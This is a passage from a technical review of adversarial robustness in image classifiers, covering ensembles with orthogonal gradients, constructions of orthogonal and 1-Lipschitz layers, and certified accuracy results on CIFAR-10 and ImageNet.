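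With ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.1, m = 5, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 4, the bound is 10% for aligned gradients and 8.7% for orthogonal ones. Tripling the smoothness parameter β to 12 raises the bound for orthogonal gradients to 68%, so in this example smoothness affects the bound far more than the angle between the gradients does.

Their training method, also called TRS, therefore adds two penalties for each pair of models. One is the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients, which is smallest when the gradients are at a right angle. They don't aim for a cosine of −1 because two models with opposite gradients would contradict each other. The other is the combined length of the gradients at the worst point near each image. PGD searches for this point during training.

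*Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) tested CIFAR-10 ensembles with a 50-step white-box PGD attack. One of the methods it compared, DVERGE, trains each model on adversarial images made using the other models in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | ℓ∞ budget 0.01 | ℓ∞ budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Output diversity (Pang and colleagues) | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient alignment (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | 8.3 | 0.6 |
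| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Orthogonal gradients only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Orthogonal gradients, short at the image itself | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The ensemble with orthogonal gradients alone kept 56.1% accuracy after a single-step attack with a budget of 0.02, but 0% after a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.01. Strong curvature would produce this result, because an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can follow it as its direction changes.

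TRS does much better, but its second penalty also makes each model harder to fool on its own, so the gain may not come from differences between models. At the usual, larger perturbation limit of 8/255, the TRS ensemble's accuracy under attack is at most 15.1%, whereas ordinary adversarial training reaches over 40%.

### Orthogonal layers in different models

When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made each model smoother by capping the largest singular value of every layer, individual models became more robust, but adversarial examples transferred between them more often. The team suggests that the cap leaves fewer possible solutions, so the models become more alike.

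The transfer rate counts only images that already fool the substitute model, so a higher rate doesn't always mean a weaker ensemble. If an attack fools the substitute on 90% of images and 50% of those transfer to the target, both models fail on 45% of images. If it fools the substitute on only 40% and 80% of those transfer, both fail on 32%.

Their remedy, LOTOS, compares matching layers in two models. It takes the input direction that one layer stretches most, feeds it into the other layer and penalises the output if its length exceeds a set limit. With a limit of zero, the second layer would not respond to the direction to which the first is most sensitive. For simple convolutional layers with one channel, they prove that controlling this direction also limits the response to the next most important ones. Penalising only the first layer worked about as well as penalising all of them, so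 the method also suits ensembles with mixed architectures.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transfer attacks from separately trained substitutes, for ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks:

| Training | No cap | Capped layers | Capped layers with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| With TRS | 30.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| With adversarial training | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |

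The cap alone provides 4.9 points of the main six-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points are about the size of the reported variation between runs. LOTOS adds more when combined with TRS, but clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower than with the capped version.

The clearest evidence for LOTOS comes from a separate test of larger ensembles without batch normalisation, a rescaling step that interferes with the cap. One ordinary network had 16.1% accuracy, and nine together had only 17.0%. With LOTOS, accuracy rose from 32.2% with three networks to 45.1% with nine. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why diversity matters. If models fail independently, and each fails less than half the time, the chance that a majority vote fails falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, if each model fails 30% of the time, a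 vote among nine fails about 10% of the time. Ordinary networks, however, clearly don't fail independently.

*DRIFT* (2025) separates the gradients of several learned input filters and reports that PGD images crafted on one filter at a budget of 4/255 rarely work on another. *CEAR* (2026) combines diverse ensembles with certification, and its transfer test also attacks one network at a time. Neither transfer test covers an attacker who targets all the filters or networks together. Attacks are also improving. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* crafts images on the averaged scores of two ordinary networks, and in its 2025 experiments it succeeded more often than earlier gradient-based attacks, even against adversarially trained targets.

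### Black-box and white-box attackers

Orthogonal gradients are most useful when the weights are secret and the attacker must use a substitute model. Even then, the evidence favours adversarial training as the main defence. In the LOTOS experiments, the adversarially trained ensembles reached about 60% accuracy under transfer attacks, while the best ensemble without adversarial training in the same table reached 41.5%. Orthogonality is better seen as a supplement that may add a few points, if the defender has the resources to train and run several models.

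Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop every black-box attack. Square Attack, for example, uses the target's own scores and needs no substitute model, so the angle between the target's gradients and another model's doesn't affect it. An attacker can also use the target's answers to train a closer substitute. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original tests of output diversity did not include its stronger, adaptive black-box attack. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest that a diverse ensemble might itself make a better substitute, but they left testing this to future work.

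Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, distinguish an attacker who doesn't know that a second model is checking the first from one who knows both models completely. Diversity helps most against the first attacker. For the second, an ensemble that averages its members' outputs is a single larger network with its own gradient. The attacker can follow that gradient and recompute it at every step, whatever the angles between the members' gradients. To resist this attack, the combined network's output must change little in every direction, and pairwise orthogonal gradients don't ensure that.

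## Making every layer orthogonal

A network built entirely from orthogonal layers can't magnify a perturbation in any direction. Researchers impose the constraint by penalising departures from orthogonality during training, computing an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, or using training steps that keep the matrix orthogonal. Convolutions and activation functions need their own constructions, and standard attention, the core of transformer networks, has no Lipschitz bound.

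### Exactly one, not at most one

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so small deviations from 1 compound. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.1 have a combined bound of 6.7, and twenty layers that each shrink a change to 90% of its length reduce it to 12% of its original length.

Layers that shrink their inputs make a network hard to train. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss from the last layer to the first, multiplying it by the transpose of each layer's matrix. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can preserve or reduce the gradient's length, but can't restore it. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this gradient norm attenuation. The layers nearest the input get the weakest gradient and learn slowly.

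Shrinking also weakens the certificates. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they shrink every change to a tenth. The scores also shrink, so a certificate that divides the margin by the bound of 1 gives a radius ten times smaller than the true constant of 0.1 would give. The product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so their product bound is exact at any depth.

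### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used the penalty

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Minimising it fully after each training step would cost too much, so they take a single extra step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This step replaces each singular value σ of W with (1 + β)σ − βσ³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Brau and colleagues point out that β = 1/2 gives the Björck iteration, a 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. In four steps, it raises a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

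Very small singular values take longer to converge because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. A value of 0.01 needs ten steps to pass 0.5. Large values can grow instead of converging. A singular value of 3 goes to −9 and then to 351, so implementations first divide the matrix by its largest singular value. According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), three iterations are often enough during training, with perhaps 15 for the finished network. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), whose software library *Orthogonium* collects these constructions, give a practical range of 12 to 25.

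Cisse and colleagues chose a much smaller β, 0.0003 on CIFAR. One step moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.5001. Close to 1, each step removes about 0.06% of the remaining error. At that rate the error would halve in roughly 1,200 steps, or three passes through the CIFAR training images, but the ordinary training steps keep pushing the matrix away from orthogonality. In their experiments the singular values still gathered tightly around 1. But the constraint holds only approximately, so it can't support a certificate by itself.

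Skip connections must be modified too. The usual kind adds a layer's output to its input, and x + f(x) can double a change in x even if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the two, with learned weights that are never negative and sum to one. At the largest perturbation tested on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, an ordinary network had 67.21% accuracy, one with orthogonal layers and ordinary sums had 61.38%, and one with orthogonal layers and averages had 69.10%. All these figures come from FGSM, the single-step attack, so they are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

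### Computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters

The layer can instead store a free matrix θ and multiply its input by W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ always produces an orthogonal matrix. Training updates θ as it would any unconstrained matrix, but the software must evaluate Φ and differentiate through it for every layer at every training step. After training, it can usually compute W once and store it.

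Two of the maps start from A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley map is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

In the 2×2 case, A has zeros on the diagonal, a single free number in the upper right corner, and the negative of that number in the lower left. If the number is 0.5, I − A has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse of I + A is that same matrix divided by 1.25. Their product has columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is the rotation matrix Q from the earlier example of an orthogonal matrix.

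| Map | Formula for W | Main cost | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … | Repeated multiplication | Rotations |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Matrix inverse | Rotations, except those with a half-turn |
| Polar | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Inverse square root | The orthogonal matrix nearest to θ |
| Cholesky | θL⁻ᵀ, where LLᵀ = θᵀθ | Factorising and solving a triangular system | The result of orthogonalising θ's columns one by one |
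| Block reflector | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Inverse of a smaller matrix | Reflections |

For the same A, the exponential map gives a rotation of 0.5 radians, or 29°, while the Cayley map gives 53°. The polar map sets every singular value to 1, which gives the matrix that the Björck iteration approaches. The Cholesky map avoids the computationally demanding square root but generally gives a matrix further from θ.

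In the block reflector, θ must have fewer columns than rows, since an invertible square θ would always give −I. With the single column (1, 2), the formula gives a matrix with columns (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). This matrix reverses any vector along (1, 2) and leaves vectors at right angles to it unchanged.

### Updates that stay orthogonal

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start from orthogonal matrices and change them only by multiplying by further orthogonal matrices. Let G be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to W. The update is

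W ← W·exp(−ηS), with S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2

where η is the step size. S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal and so is the new W. Computing S from G discards the part of the gradient that would lengthen W's columns or change the angles between them. This is called optimisation on a manifold, the manifold being the curved surface that orthogonal matrices form in the space of all matrices.

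The exponential took too much computation for this until Hu and colleagues noticed that large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of its series are enough. They choose the number of terms by the size of the update A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Below 0.05 they use I + A + A²/2. They add the cubic term up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term up to 1, and compute the full exponential only for larger updates. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

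Stopping the series at A²/2 introduces a small error. If A turns one plane by 0.03 radians, the shortened series also lengthens vectors in that plane by about one part in ten million. Every step lengthens them, so the error reaches about 0.1% after 10,000 such steps. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

They also wanted to use Lookahead, which periodically averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. But the average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. Averaging the identity with Q, for example, gives columns of length 0.89. Their version returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum of the updates made since then, which gives nearly the same average and keeps the matrix orthogonal. Leaving out either correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by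 about a percentage point.

Anyone implementing the method should follow the formula rather than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode exponentiates an average of projected gradients without first multiplying by Wᵀ, so the result is not orthogonal in general.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small kernel to every patch, but the layer as a whole is still a matrix. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), the matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, far too many to orthogonalise directly. Constraining the kernel alone doesn't work because neighbouring patches overlap. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length one, but sliding it along a one-dimensional signal turns a constant signal of 1s into 1.4 everywhere and shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to values of size 0.2.

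Cisse and colleagues allow for the overlap between patches by scaling the output down. In a 3 × 3 convolution each pixel belongs to nine patches, so a kernel whose reshaped matrix has orthonormal rows can amplify a change in the input by at most √9 = 3, and dividing the output by 3 ensures that the layer doesn't amplify it at all. Some kernels don't need this correction. One that copies the central pixel already preserves length, so dividing its output by 3 causes the attenuation that orthogonality was meant to prevent. Li and colleagues found that bounds of this type push a network towards layers with low Lipschitz constants and limit what it can express.

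With the usual small kernels, useful orthogonal convolutions need several channels. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, perhaps reversing its sign. Their statement holds only if the kernel is small relative to the image. For example, on a circular signal of four values, the kernel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) also preserves length.

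Li and colleagues construct orthogonal convolution kernels with a method called BCOP. It uses a projector P, a matrix that splits the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts. One part stays where it is and the other moves one pixel along. Neither the split nor the shift changes the total length. In the simplest case with two channels, the first channel stays in place and the second shifts. Alternating horizontal and vertical shifts, with a different projector each time, builds a larger kernel, and an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels. A k × k kernel needs 2k − 1 such pieces.

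The number of dimensions that don't move is a whole number, so small training steps can't change it. The set of orthogonal convolutions is therefore split into separate pieces, and training stays in the piece where it starts. For a one-dimensional kernel of width 3 with 64 channels, the formula that Li and colleagues derive gives 258 pieces. They prove that doubling the number of channels brings all the convolutions that BCOP can build into one piece, though this requires four times as many parameters. Even then, BCOP can't produce every two-dimensional orthogonal convolution.

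**Exponentials of kernels.** Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, extend the exponential map to convolutions. Flipping a kernel horizontally and vertically, and swapping its input and output channels, transposes the matrix of the whole layer. Subtracting this flipped kernel from the original therefore makes the layer's matrix skew-symmetric. Their layer, SOC, applies the resulting kernel L repeatedly and adds up the results:

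x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2! + L⋆L⋆L⋆x/3! + …

where ⋆ stands for convolution. They prove that keeping k terms gives an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, where J is the matrix of the layer that applies L once and ‖J‖ its largest singular value. With ‖J‖ held to 1.8 and 12 terms, the error is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. A 20-layer SOC network trained on CIFAR-10 in 54.6% less time than its BCOP counterpart. The drawback is that the finished network still runs every one of those convolutions. Boissin and colleagues merge them into a single larger kernel, which saves memory but not much time, because graphics processors handle small kernels best.

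A Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies, and a convolution that wraps around at the edges acts on each frequency separately, as a small matrix with one row and one column per channel. If all these matrices are orthogonal, so is the whole convolution. The Cayley convolution of 2021 makes them orthogonal with the Cayley map, LOT uses the polar map, and BRO uses the block reflector.

On a circular signal of two values, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the constant part by 1.4 and the alternating part by −0.2. The polar map changes these factors to 1 and −1, and transforming back gives the kernel (0, 1), which only shifts the signal. For real images, the resulting kernels are usually as large as the image. Leaving them in frequency form takes less computation, but then every layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training. Both transforms involve complex numbers,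 so the network can't make full use of low-precision hardware.

LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, goes back to shifting. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of the four directions), and multiplies by Rᵀ. This is mathematically an orthogonal convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel whose corners are zero, but Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free, and it doesn't require computing the kernel. Shifting every channel worked less well than shifting a quarter of them, and shifting none was far worse because the pixels could no longer interact.

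The shifts wrap around at the edges. Filling the gap with zeros would also keep the constant at or below 1, but it would lose anything shifted off the edge. Wrapping hides where the edges are, so LipNeXt also adds a learned number to each position. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while a BRO network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes.

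Practical networks also use strides, which skip positions to reduce the image's size, and dilation, which spreads the kernel's entries apart. BCOP handles only a stride of one. But if the stride equals the kernel's width, the patches don't overlap, and orthogonalising the reshaped kernel is enough. Boissin and colleagues' adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC, 2025) merges such a kernel with a BCOP kernel. It supports strides, dilation, separate groups of channels, and transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image. On ImageNet, it took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution. *LipSSD* (2026) applies these methods to an object detector. It uses reshaped kernels in the standard layers and AOC in a dilated layer, which reshaping doesn't support.

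### Nearly orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, guarantee only that a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Their method, AOL, divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. For example, if θ has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both rows of θᵀθ sum to 1.6, so AOL divides each column by √1.6 ≈ 1.26. This reduces the singular values from 1.26 and 0.63 to 1 and 0.5.

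The calculation needs no inverse or iteration and works for any linear layer, including convolutions. When the columns are already orthogonal, each sum is the column's squared length, so the result is exactly orthogonal. Any overlap between columns makes the divisor larger, which shrinks the output. Training for large margins should therefore reduce the overlap, and Prach and Lampert found that the learned matrices were close to orthogonal.

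*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) brings AOL, orthogonal layers and several others into one framework. It also introduces SLL, a layer with a skip connection and an activation function built in:

x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b)

The simplest D is a diagonal matrix containing the sums from AOL. With one feature, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. It maps 3 to −3 and leaves −2 unchanged, so it preserves length even though ReLU alone does not. If θ has orthonormal columns and every ReLU is active, the layer reflects its input as the block reflector does.

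### Activation functions that preserve length

ReLU never magnifies a change in its input, but it blocks the gradient wherever that input is negative. If half the entries are negative and the gradient is spread evenly, each ReLU multiplies the gradient's length by about 0.71. After twenty ReLUs, only about a thousandth of the length remains, even if every matrix between them is orthogonal.

MinMax avoids this by sorting values in pairs. It turns both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) into (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges the entries, so the vector's length stays the same. The gradient passes back through the same rearrangement. GroupSort does this with larger groups. Taking the absolute value also preserves length, because it changes only signs.

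Hu and colleagues show that MinMax is the same as rotating each pair of values by 45°, taking the absolute value of one of the two, and rotating the pair back. For example, (1, 3) rotates to (−1.41, 2.83), and removing the minus sign and rotating back gives (3, 1). The orthogonal layers before and after can learn these rotations, so LipNeXt only takes the absolute value of some channels, three quarters of them by default, and leaves the rest unchanged.

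Brau and colleagues discuss whether such networks can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Networks with GroupSort and suitably limited weights can do so for functions with a single output, although the proof covers ℓ∞ distances rather than the ℓ2 distances used for certificates. A 2025 theorem establishes the same result for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections, which suggests that SLL's skip connection does more than make training easier. The question is still open for functions with several outputs, such as the class scores of a classifier.

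### Why standard attention has no bound

An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. The weights come from the products of pairs of tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

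Their proof uses a token equal to zero. Its product with every other token is zero, so all the attention weights are equal and its output is the plain average of the tokens. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster the output changes when the token moves away from zero. Take three tokens, each a single number: 0, 10 and −10. With all the learned weights set to 1, the first token's output is 0. Moving that token to 0.1 gives the second token most of the attention weight and raises the output to 5.8. The rate of change at zero is about 67, and with tokens of 100 and −100 it would be about 6,667.

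If the tokens stay within a fixed range, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is finite, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot products with negative squared distances. Their version has a bound that holds for all inputs if the two matrices used to compare tokens are the same. In the ℓ2 norm, this bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens, so quadrupling the number of tokens more than doubles it.

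Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem. It divides by the spread of a token's values, so it can magnify a change without limit as the spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt keeps much of the transformer's overall design but replaces attention with shifts.

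### Choosing a construction

"None" in the inference column means no more work than an unconstrained layer of the same shape.

| Construction | Exactness | Extra training cost | Extra inference cost | Supported layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | Approximate, with no guarantee | One small update per step | None | Dense and convolutional |
| BCOP | Orthogonal up to iteration error | High | None once the kernel is stored | Convolutions with stride 1 |
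| AOC | Orthogonal up to iteration error | Up to about 13% | None once the kernel is stored | Convolutions with strides, dilation, groups or transposition |
| SOC | Orthogonal up to a proven error | Several convolutions per layer | Several convolutions per layer | Convolutions; Orthogonium's version adds strides and groups |
| Cayley, LOT, BRO | Orthogonal if edges wrap around | Fourier transforms and a matrix map at each frequency | Two Fourier transforms per layer | Dense and convolutional |
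| AOL | Constant at most 1, nearly orthogonal after training | Low | None | Any linear layer |
| SLL | Constant at most 1 | Low | None | Blocks with skip connections |
| LipNeXt | Orthogonal after periodic correction | Up to five matrix multiplications per update | None | Square matrices, combined with shifts |

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods, because the best choice depends on the available memory, computing time and target radius. Prach and colleagues compare many of them on memory, speed and certified accuracy. AOC is probably the easiest place to start for an existing convolutional network with strides, since it replaces ordinary convolutions directly. LipNeXt is more attractive for a very large network designed from scratch.

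Orthogonium provides AOC, SOC, AOL and SLL through one interface, along with suitable activation functions and skip connections. It replaces batch normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't rescale, which limits the Lipschitz constant.

Boissin and colleagues also test each layer by computing its singular values. These tests revealed that the published formula for an activation function called HouseHolder lacked a factor of 1/√2. Its Lipschitz constant was therefore √2 instead of 1, so a network with twenty such activations could have had a bound of 1,024 where its designers assumed 1. Even the corrected layers are verified only to within the tests' tolerance, which for some methods allows singular values to be off by 0.005. If the largest singular value in each of twenty layers were too high by that much, the bound would be 1.10.

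## Certifying a network of orthogonal layers, and what the certificates show

A network built from orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the only other number needed to certify an image is its margin. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm smaller than the margin divided by √2 can change the prediction. Without extra training data, the best such network certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255, up from 61.4% in 2021. Most of that rise seems to come from better training and larger networks rather than from the choice of orthogonal layer. The certified radius is also very small when measured in ℓ∞, and a software error can make the guarantee false.

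### From margin to radius

Let F be the network's vector of scores, with Lipschitz constant L, and let y be the top class for an image x. For any other class j, the gap F_y(x) − F_j(x) is the inner product of the scores with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so a perturbation δ changes the gap by at most

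√2·‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖

Before the perturbation, every gap is at least the margin M. No other class can therefore overtake y as long as

‖δ‖ < M/(√2·L)

With L = 1, a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141 requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. An image with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 has a margin of 0.3 and a certified radius of 0.212, or 54/255. If the highest-scoring class is correct, the image counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 but not at 72/255. The whole calculation takes one pass through the network.

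The √2 is also the distance between two orthogonal unit class vectors. In a network with a 1-Lipschitz encoder and a linear output layer, a perturbation δ changes the gap between two classes by at most ‖δ‖ times the distance between their class vectors. Two unit class vectors at 60° are a distance of 1 apart, so a gap of 0.20 between those classes allows a radius of 0.20 instead of 0.14. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, normalise the last layer of their network, BRONet, and replace the general formula with a bound adapted to that layer.

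The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest class boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that, for two classes and a single score, the two are equal if the score changes at the full rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. Most networks' scores change more slowly than that, so their true robustness is better than their certificates. Lai and colleagues measured both bounds for a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, which had 81.1% accuracy on clean images:

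| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

If the certificates are sound, the true robust accuracy lies within a range about six points wide at 36/255 and 22 points wide at 108/255.

### Training for larger margins

An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores. This raises the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so it has to learn features that separate the classes by a greater distance.

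If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii can add up to at most d, since otherwise some point between them would have to be assigned to both classes. Training therefore has to divide a limited amount of margin among the images.

The most common approach subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so that the correct class must win by more than m. Brau and colleagues give √2·L·ε as a typical offset, which is 0.20 for a budget of 36/255. The loss also divides the scores by a temperature t. For an image with two possible classes, a margin of 0.3 and t = 0.25, the correct class gets a probability of 77% without the offset, and the gradient that raises its score is proportional to the remaining 23%. With the offset, the probability is 60% and the gradient is proportional to 40%. Prach and colleagues doubled the offset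 to 2√2·ε to help the margin carry over to new images. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

A related loss, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. The network certifies an image at radius ε exactly when the artificial class doesn't have the highest score, so ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes trains the network directly for certification. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the offset for each image according to which wrong classes are close. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify.

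Lai and colleagues criticise another method, which subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss. It rewards an extra unit of margin equally whether the image has a tiny margin or a huge one, and the reward switches on abruptly when the image becomes correctly classified. Their own loss, logit annealing, is

−T·(1 − p)^β·log p

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all the scores by T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss for images that already have a comfortable margin. In a two-class example with their usual settings (T = 0.75, an offset of 2 and β = 5), this factor is 0.65 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.16 for a margin of 1.4.

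Logit annealing brings modest gains at small radii. On CIFAR-10, using it instead of cross-entropy in a small ten-layer network raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The 62.1% with cross-entropy also shows that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins doesn't always have certificates close to zero, although Brau and colleagues warn that it may.

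### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues compiled for networks trained without generated images. LiResNet is an earlier network, partly from the same group. Training encourages its convolutions to have a small Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee it.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
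| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC (2021) | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT (2022) | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small (2026) | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
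| LipNeXt, large (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The ranking depends on the radius. AOL is well behind at 36/255 but still has the best result at 108/255, though its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters adds two points at 36/255 but subtracts 2.6 at 108/255. Reporting only one radius can therefore make either network look better.

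Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255 has risen similarly, from 29.2% with Cayley to 44.1% with the large LipNeXt. With generated training images, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. These appear to be the best published figures for deterministic ℓ2 certificates as of late 2026.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with two billion parameters for each target radius. The network for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. The network for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

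LipNeXt's reported lead over earlier work is eight points at radius 1 and three points at 36/255. At radius 1, that lead is over a LiResNet with only 51 million parameters, which certified 14.2%. At 36/255, the paper's table includes a BRONet with 86 million parameters that reached 40.7% using two million generated images. LipNeXt leads that network by only half a point with more than twenty times as many parameters, though it used no generated images.

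Making the network larger continues to help. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues kept the network at 32 layers and quadrupled its width, which raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping earlier, with certified accuracy of 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128.

### Whether orthogonality itself helps

In the cleanest comparison, Lai and colleagues took the LiResNet architecture and replaced only its main convolutional layers. All versions used the logit annealing loss and four million generated CIFAR-10 images.

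| Convolutional layer | Exactly orthogonal by design | Number of layers | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | Yes | 2 | 59 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| Cholesky | Yes | 6 | 68 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 |
| Cayley | Yes | 6 | 68 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| SOC | Yes | 12 | 83 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| BRO | Yes | 12 | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| SLL | No | 12 | 83 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 |
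| Lipschitz-regularised | No | 12 | 83 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |

BRO beats the regularised layers by 0.2 points at 36/255. With 10,000 test images, each of these figures has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. BRO has fewer parameters, which is a slight advantage. LOT, Cholesky and Cayley were tested with fewer layers because they need more memory, so their lower scores may reflect depth more than the type of layer. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, the regularised network scored 27.6% and BRO scored 27.2%.

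Certified accuracy with Cayley layers was 61.4% in the 2021 network and is 77.7% in this one. Both networks map free parameters to orthogonal matrices in the same way, so the extra 16 points must come from the architecture, the loss and the generated images.

The ImageNet results of Lai and colleagues show the same pattern. Changing the loss, the pooling and the convolutions raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 37.6%. BRO layers, added last, accounted for 0.5 of those 2.3 points. At 72/255, they accounted for 1.1 points of a 2.8-point gain.

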